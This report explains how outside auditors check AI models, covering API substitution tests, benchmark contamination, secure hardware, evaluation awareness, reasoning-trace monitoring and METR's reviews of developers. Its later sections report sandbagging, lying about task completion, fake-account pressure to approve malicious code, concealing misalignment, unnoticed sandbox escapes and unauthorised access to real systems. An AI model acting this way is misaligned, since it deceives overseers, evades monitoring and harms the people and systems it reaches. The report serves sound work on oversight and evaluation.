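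Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one such test. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, then collects 10 answers to each from the company's interface and 10 from a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts how often the two have the same token in the same position. It then calculates

D = (average match among the interface's answers) + (average match among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

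If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If answers match in 40% of positions within each set but only 35% between the sets, D is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original D, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

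In simulations with five models, the test detected compressed and watermarked copies at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit copies. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't show why a service differs, since a software error can change the outputs as much as deliberate compression. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so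 others can repeat the test.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the auditor sends 100 prompts to the interface, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy. A program scores every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be, then finds where the interface's answer to each prompt ranks among the 100 trusted ones. If the models are the same, each answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over the 100 prompts. If they cluster at one end, the models probably differ.

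The researchers varied the share of answers that came from a substitute from none to all and averaged the test's detection rates. The averages were 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit ones. On two of the three 8-bit copies, the test did about as well as one that raised alarms at random 5% of the time. It averaged 86% or more when a company had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules.

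This test also avoided a false alarm that Gao and colleagues' test raised. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position, so their test flagged it every time. When the researchers put the space back, their test flagged the service 21% of the time.

Mixing models makes detection harder. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from an 8-bit copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test detected fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the copy. Gao and colleagues had reported a much higher rate, 77.4%, perhaps because their figure also covers 4-bit and watermarked copies, which are probably easier to detect.

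### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They may choose another temperature, penalise repeated words or add a system message, usually without telling customers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, had to adapt both earlier tests to allow for such choices. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a company that sent 10% of requests to another model. Mei and colleagues work for the company TokenRhythm and were comparing these tests with their own.

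Their method scores each answer with

z = Σ(s − h) / √Σv

where s is a token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it), h is the surprisal expected at that point, and v is its variance. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that change every answer. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than about 5 to 8 in 200. The exact limit comes from running the trusted copy with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

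The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. The table shows how often the method detected a company that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model, same family) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (same family, different design) | 73% | 100% |
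| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release is the hardest to detect, and an auditor who worries that a developer has supplied an older checkpoint faces much the same problem. With long answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate was no higher than 7% even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. An alarm doesn't prove fraud, since the method usually flagged a service that openly adds its own system message.

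### Closed models have no outside reference

These tests need a trusted copy of the model, which anyone can make if the developer publishes the weights. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights can make one. Some interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are stronger evidence than text alone. An auditor still needs a trusted copy to know what those probabilities should be.

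Outsiders can at least compare a reseller with the developer's official interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 endpoints (model connections) from three of the services with a program that identifies a model by its answers to specially chosen prompts. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers.

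Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. An endpoint that passes the comparison may later serve a different model. Because the comparison uses the official interface as its reference, it can't show whether the developer has changed the model behind that interface.

Gao and colleagues point out that an auditor can use an interface's earlier answers as the reference, so an evaluator could compare a closed model's answers before and after release. But a difference might come only from a new filter or system message, and these tests often don't detect a switch to a closely related model.

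### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

Even if evaluators test the right model, its training data may have included the questions or answers, or it may be able to look them up during the test. This is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable because the original fixes for its tasks are public.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's test for contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

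OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage when the tests require details that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In one case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's reasoning trace shows it recalling that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

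OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its experiment shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. Later results suggest the effect could be large. The six best models on the Vals AI leaderboard score at least 95.4%, so each failed at most 23 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The models may have remembered the fixes or inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict.

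OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some tests reject correct work, which can lower a score, and others pass incomplete fixes, which can raise it. A new benchmark may therefore reduce contamination without making scores more accurate.

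### Who could see FrontierMath

Even with a private benchmark, it matters who can see the questions. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns these problems and can see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

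Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. The Decoder reported that the public learned of the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known the details. Epoch has since said it should have been more open with them.

In a statement posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Outsiders can't check this assurance from the developer. The arrangement also gave OpenAI, but not its competitors, the chance to study what the benchmark tested, even if OpenAI never did so.

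The 50 held-out problems were meant to provide an independent check, but Epoch was still finalising them after the o3 announcement. Such a small set could reveal only a large effect from contamination. If a model would score about 25% on both the held-out problems and the other 250 without contamination, its two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. OpenAI also receives the text of the held-out problems, so it could in principle solve them itself or train a model on similar ones.

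### Hidden questions and hidden weights

In July 2026 NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Developers can volunteer models for testing on datasets contributed by researchers, which NIST keeps hidden so that no developer sees the questions in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Developers will see how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST warns that the first results will cover too few tasks to predict general performance.

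Even if an auditor keeps its dataset private, the developer could record the questions when the auditor sends them to the developer's servers. For this reason, according to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, and the fully private questions stayed hidden. Epoch AI notes a similar dilemma with open-weight models. The developer's own service is a good reference for how a model should perform, but it often has weaker data security than outside hosts, so evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks.

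Running the model on the auditor's computers would keep the questions private, but the developer would have to hand over its weights. They are expensive to produce, and someone might steal them. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner, and let P_E and R_M be the same for the other side. There is a mutual privacy problem when

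P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an auditor may need a version of the model without safeguards, while a developer may want to read the test transcripts to check an alarming result. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A leak of test questions could ruin a benchmark and, if the questions concern cyberattacks or weapons, spread dangerous information.

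### Secure hardware

Some chips include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also issue a signed record, called an attestation, of the software and weights it has loaded. The record contains a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. If the hash recorded during an audit matches the one recorded when customers use the model, the weights are the same.

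Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without this protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

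The 2.9% loss of output is the most relevant figure for a commercial service, because such a service handles many requests at once. That is a small loss in exchange for knowing which model is running, but the experiment used a small model on a single chip. The largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the loss could be quite different for them.

The company has to agree to use the protected mode. Outsiders need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The attestation should cover system messages and filters as well as weights.

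In principle, the same hardware could solve the mutual privacy problem. The developer would load encrypted weights, the auditor would load encrypted questions, and the hardware would output only the score. But if neither side could read the transcripts, both would struggle to spot cheating or broken tasks. This approach therefore suits multiple-choice questions better than long agentic tasks, which may also need an internet connection that could leak information.

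### Cryptographic proofs

A company can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof anyone can check that those weights produced the answer. Auditors wouldn't need to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing the proofs takes a great deal of computation.

Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. A language model makes one prediction per token, so at that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 28 days, and a large language model needs far more computation per prediction. Researchers have since designed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the computational overhead for large ones as substantial. On these figures,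 secure hardware is much closer to being practical than such proofs.

Neither method shows what a model saw in training. But the developer could publish a hash of the weights before the auditor writes the questions. If an attestation later shows that the tested model had the same weights, those questions can't have been in its training data, although very similar ones might have been. For questions that existed before the developer fixed the weights, the auditor needs evidence from the developer about how it trained the model.

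## Evidence an auditor needs from inside the developer

An auditor who has the right model and questions the model has never seen can still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. This detection, called evaluation awareness, may lead a model to behave better in a test than in use. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, if a low score would be to its advantage. In both cases, the outputs can look just like those of a model that is actually safe or actually weak.

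### Good results from a model that suspects a test

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before its release. In one condition, high scores could lead to unlearning (training that removes an ability) or blocked deployment, so the model had an incentive to score below 50%. It still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any task of this kind. GPT-5 had sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

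Apollo also checked whether the model's text suggested it suspected an alignment test. It found at least moderate signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none of the comparison samples without it. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The incentive seems to have revealed that this was a test. GPT-5.5 may have been honest, or it may have answered well because it had inferred what the testers were looking for.

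The figures are weak evidence that the model was honest. Only 0.4% of its answers were wrong. Even if all of these came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model still got about 99% of those samples right, assuming each sample is one question. It therefore did well whether or not it voiced suspicion, but it may sometimes have been suspicious without saying so.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. If the model suspected a test, it would probably have lied less, so that possibility gives little reason to discount the result.

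Suspicion of being tested has since become much more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, an auditor has few unsuspicious runs to compare with the suspicious ones. If 1,000 runs showed no bad behaviour, only about 40 of them would be free of suspicion, and 40 such runs can rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

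Evaluation awareness doesn't always change behaviour. A model's output may describe a scenario as artificial even though the model behaves as it otherwise would have. An auditor could check for an effect by comparing tests with records of real use, which the developer holds. With white-box access, an auditor could also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. More realistic tests would help too. Anthropic is working on these, but it acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than it believes (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

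A developer and an auditor can agree about how a model behaves but disagree about why. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated.

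In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. On METR's view, behavioural tests contribute little on their own, because neither more misbehaviour nor much less would be reassuring. METR accepts this limitation and says that only deep access to the developer's internal systems could show whether a model has improved or is just better at evading monitoring.

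There is little public evidence so far that models sandbag on their own initiative. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. But the AISI report is a year old, and successful sandbagging would be hard to detect.

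### What reasoning traces add

A model's reasoning trace may contain a plan to fail a question deliberately. METR looked for such plans in 81 transcripts from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff read 30 in full, all from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. A monitor built on GPT-5 screened the other 51, which came from RE-Bench and a set of tests about subverting oversight. It flagged seven, but METR's reviewers decided all seven were false alarms.

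The evidence is fairly weak. In an earlier check, the same kind of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did equally well here and the transcripts were independent, finding no sandbagging reasoning in 51 transcripts would still be consistent with its presence in up to about 7% of similar runs. METR also hadn't analysed the traces from all the runs behind its time-horizon estimate, though it hoped to in future evaluations.

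Traces also help an auditor distinguish between models that act identically. In one scenario, an executive who was about to delete the model was trapped, and the model could cancel the emergency response. It didn't cancel the response in any of 10 runs, but in at least one it considered doing so. An auditor who saw only its actions could not have distinguished it from a model that never considered cancelling.

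But a trace is not a full record of how a model reached its answer, and recent models can do more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes among the models tested (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). This doesn't show that a model can plan a deception silently, but it makes a clean trace less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

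Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

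If traces become less informative, auditors can look at actions, but these may not be enough. AISI asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

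How much a trace reveals also depends on training. If a developer penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour in its trace, the model may learn to stop writing about it and still misbehave. An auditor can't tell from the trace whether this has happened, so METR had to ask OpenAI.

### The assurances METR relied on

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November 2025, the day after it received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI answered the most important ones five days later. METR published a summary of these answers, which it calls developer assurances, and matched each to an assumption in its risk assessment. The last column of the table below gives the consequences if an assurance were false.

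| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance | If it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A low score might reflect suppression, and clean traces would mean little |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The measured abilities fit the trend in training compute; OpenAI had no particular reason to think traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed | Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to this one |
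| METR's results agree with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | The real time horizon could be much longer than METR's estimate |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | A model of limited ability could still do serious damage or corrupt the evidence |
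| The 20-hour upper bound on the projected time horizon is reasonable | OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind it | The six-month forecast could be too low |

METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and had assumed they were true.

A false assurance would do more harm in some rows than in others. METR had other evidence that the model was only a modest improvement on GPT-5. The new model failed all five attempts at each of two long software projects, as GPT-5 had, and its scores on other benchmarks had risen only slightly, though some of those scores also came from OpenAI. For the assurances about training, METR had almost no other evidence. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep misaligned reasoning out of its traces, METR's search of 81 transcripts might have produced the same results.

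The wording of the assurances also matters. OpenAI ruled out "direct" training pressure on the traces, but a model rewarded for outputs that look good may also learn to write reasoning that looks good. The strength of OpenAI's statement that it knew of no contradictory evidence depends on how thoroughly it looked for such evidence. "Some human oversight" could mean anything from occasional brief checks to careful review of every action.

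An auditor could check many of these statements with the right documents. The training reward code would show whether training penalised particular kinds of reasoning. Internal test results would show whether OpenAI had seen higher scores than METR, and access records would show what the model could do on OpenAI's systems. The auditor would still need a way to know that the records were complete.

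Two episodes from the evaluation show how inside information can help. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR would have struggled to find this from the outputs, since a fault in a model's setup can look like an ordinary weakness of the model. In the second episode, METR chose the 60-day allowance for unreleased models in its projection before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, so OpenAI's answer could not have influenced the choice. Confidential information then made METR more confident in its upper bound.

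### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a broader attempt to combine tests with internal information. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also described how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR combined this with its tests of public models, published research and the results of an exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR then wrote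 a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which non-public information it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

The assessment sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, which capability tests can help measure. Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. An auditor can learn something about motive from behavioural tests and traces, but opportunity depends on the company's permissions, monitoring and security, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

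METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the agents' limited ability, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The exercise assessed whole companies rather than one model before its release. This suits the danger, because a company may use a powerful model internally long before customers can. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that deep access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed, and that repeating such assessments periodically is more promising than testing each model at release. METR wrote this for its funders, so it had reason to present the project favourably. The companies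 also took part voluntarily and could withdraw or redact non-public information.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed a developer's arguments about its own risks. In October 2025 it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after reading redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. METR's next such review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly but could improve parts of the report with more analysis.

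METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR published a second review that took Anthropic's planned changes into account, but it still recommends the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews lets readers see the developer's case as it stood before outside criticism.

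Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The argument is meant to hold even if one of these layers is weaker than Anthropic believes. The report lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

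Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

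Readers need to know why METR agreed with Anthropic, not only that it did, because the reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe. An argument based on good monitoring or successful alignment could still apply, at least in part, to a more capable model.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they had only the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence but could not examine the systems themselves. METR calls their review relatively lightweight.

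METR had much more information in November, when it assessed the risk from AI automating Anthropic's research, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and the private version of its report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Both judgements can be correct because such a threshold is meant to give warning before a danger becomes serious.

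To find out whether monitoring works, someone has to try to evade it. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying this at OpenAI in 2026. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. An auditor with access only to the finished model could not have discovered this. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

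### Access Levels and AI Assurance Levels

These projects gave auditors such different kinds of evidence that the term "external evaluation" is too broad to be of much use. Two papers propose scales to describe the differences. Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels by what an evaluator receives, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can provide. The claims in the table follow from the access or checking at each level.

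| Level | What it involves | Claims it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The model can do at least this much; a published score is reproducible |
| Access Level 2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The model probably can't do much more, even after fine-tuning on relevant data |
| Access Level 3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Suppressing signs of test recognition does not change the behaviour studied |
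| AI Assurance Level 1 | A time-limited audit, similar to the better outside evaluations today | The system passed the agreed tests, assuming the developer's statements are true |
| AI Assurance Level 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the developer's statements | Internal records support the developer's main safety claims |
| AI Assurance Level 3 | Deeper and more sustained verification | The main safety claims hold without taking any critical fact on trust |
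| AI Assurance Level 4 | Continuous verification that can withstand deception | The developer is keeping an agreement, even if it has a motive to hide a breach |

High access doesn't guarantee high assurance. Having a model's weights for a week would help an auditor find hidden abilities, but the auditor could still have no way to check how the company uses the model. High assurance without high access is harder to imagine, since an auditor can hardly rule out deception without seeing a great deal.

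The *Frontier Risk Report* doesn't fit neatly on the access scale. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access, but it also received much more than minimal information about the companies. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed an internal document, a kind of review the scale was not designed for.

Most readers want to know how far they can rely on a conclusion, and the assurance scale is better suited to that question. On this scale, the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation was roughly Level 1, because METR took several critical facts on trust. METR's work in 2026 has elements of Level 2. Brundage and colleagues see Level 1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The higher levels need methods that are not yet ready. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for international treaties,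 where one country would not accept another's assurances.

The levels also help match a claim to the evidence it needs. To show that a model scored poorly because it lacks the capability, a developer should give auditors fine-tuning access and information about training. If a developer claims its internal monitoring would stop a misaligned model, even full access to the weights is not enough, because the claim is about the company's systems as well as the model.

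### Security, cost and trade secrets

Every additional organisation with access to a model or its documentation is another target for thieves. METR, for example, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Casper and colleagues reply that de facto white-box access, which prevents copying, secure rooms at the company, and contracts that penalise leaks can reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument and point to other industries that let outsiders handle sensitive material. These measures address the risk of stolen weights well, but they are less complete protection for what auditors remember, such as the weaknesses of a company's monitoring.

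The auditor's own material also needs protection. OpenAI gave METR an interface that showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces but had no setting to prevent OpenAI from retaining METR's data. An auditor may therefore have to choose between reading the reasoning and keeping its test questions private.

A more practical objection is the effort and money required. METR says staff at all four companies put substantial effort into the *Frontier Risk Report*, which had no established template. METR itself raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though this money also funds other work. Periodic assessments of a whole company could save some effort by covering several models at once. Some useful checks also take fairly little work. The exercises against monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI each took one or two people three weeks.

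Preparing for an audit can also benefit the developer by exposing gaps in its own investigation. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, before METR had analysed anything. The first search had missed this incident because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

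Developers also worry about trade secrets, such as training methods and plans for future models. METR accepts that developers may reasonably check a report for confidential technical details. An auditor can often use a secret without publishing it, as METR did with the information behind its 20-hour upper bound. But readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement of evidence they can't see, and the developer may have a say in how much of that judgement the auditor publishes.

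## Who decides what is published

Most disagreements between a developer and an auditor begin in private, in draft reports and calls. Their contract mainly determines whether readers learn of these disagreements, because the law rarely requires either side to publish the auditor's findings.

### Confidentiality and approval

An auditor usually signs a nondisclosure agreement before it receives an unreleased model or internal documents, and the agreement restricts much more than the final report. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Its staff may not comment on developers based on non-public information. METR even warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because that also reveals information. An employee who knows from confidential work that a developer's public claim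 is wrong therefore can't say so unless public evidence also shows it.

Some contracts also require the developer to approve the report. Before METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look for confidential details and leave its judgements about safety alone. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

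OpenAI's right of approval could have covered the most important part of METR's report. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, and on incidents OpenAI told it about to judge that the company would probably notice catastrophic misalignment. Both conclusions were fairly favourable to OpenAI. Unfavourable conclusions from the same evidence would have needed the same approval, and nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have given it.

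### Redactions

OpenAI asked METR to make one cut to its review of the gpt-oss tests, removing a description of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But the cut came from the passage about OpenAI's criteria for "High" capability, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed. Readers can't see how the paper changed on the point where the two organizations most clearly disagreed, and they know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

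An auditor who has read the full text can also judge the developer's redactions on readers' behalf. METR (2025) found that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions in its first sabotage risk report. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

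Some of METR's 2026 reports include a "redaction summary statement". One is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. According to the statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the report notes it.

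The value of such a statement depends on what the auditor considers important. METR makes a similar statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* and calls this judgement subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not consider the cuts relevant enough to mention individually.

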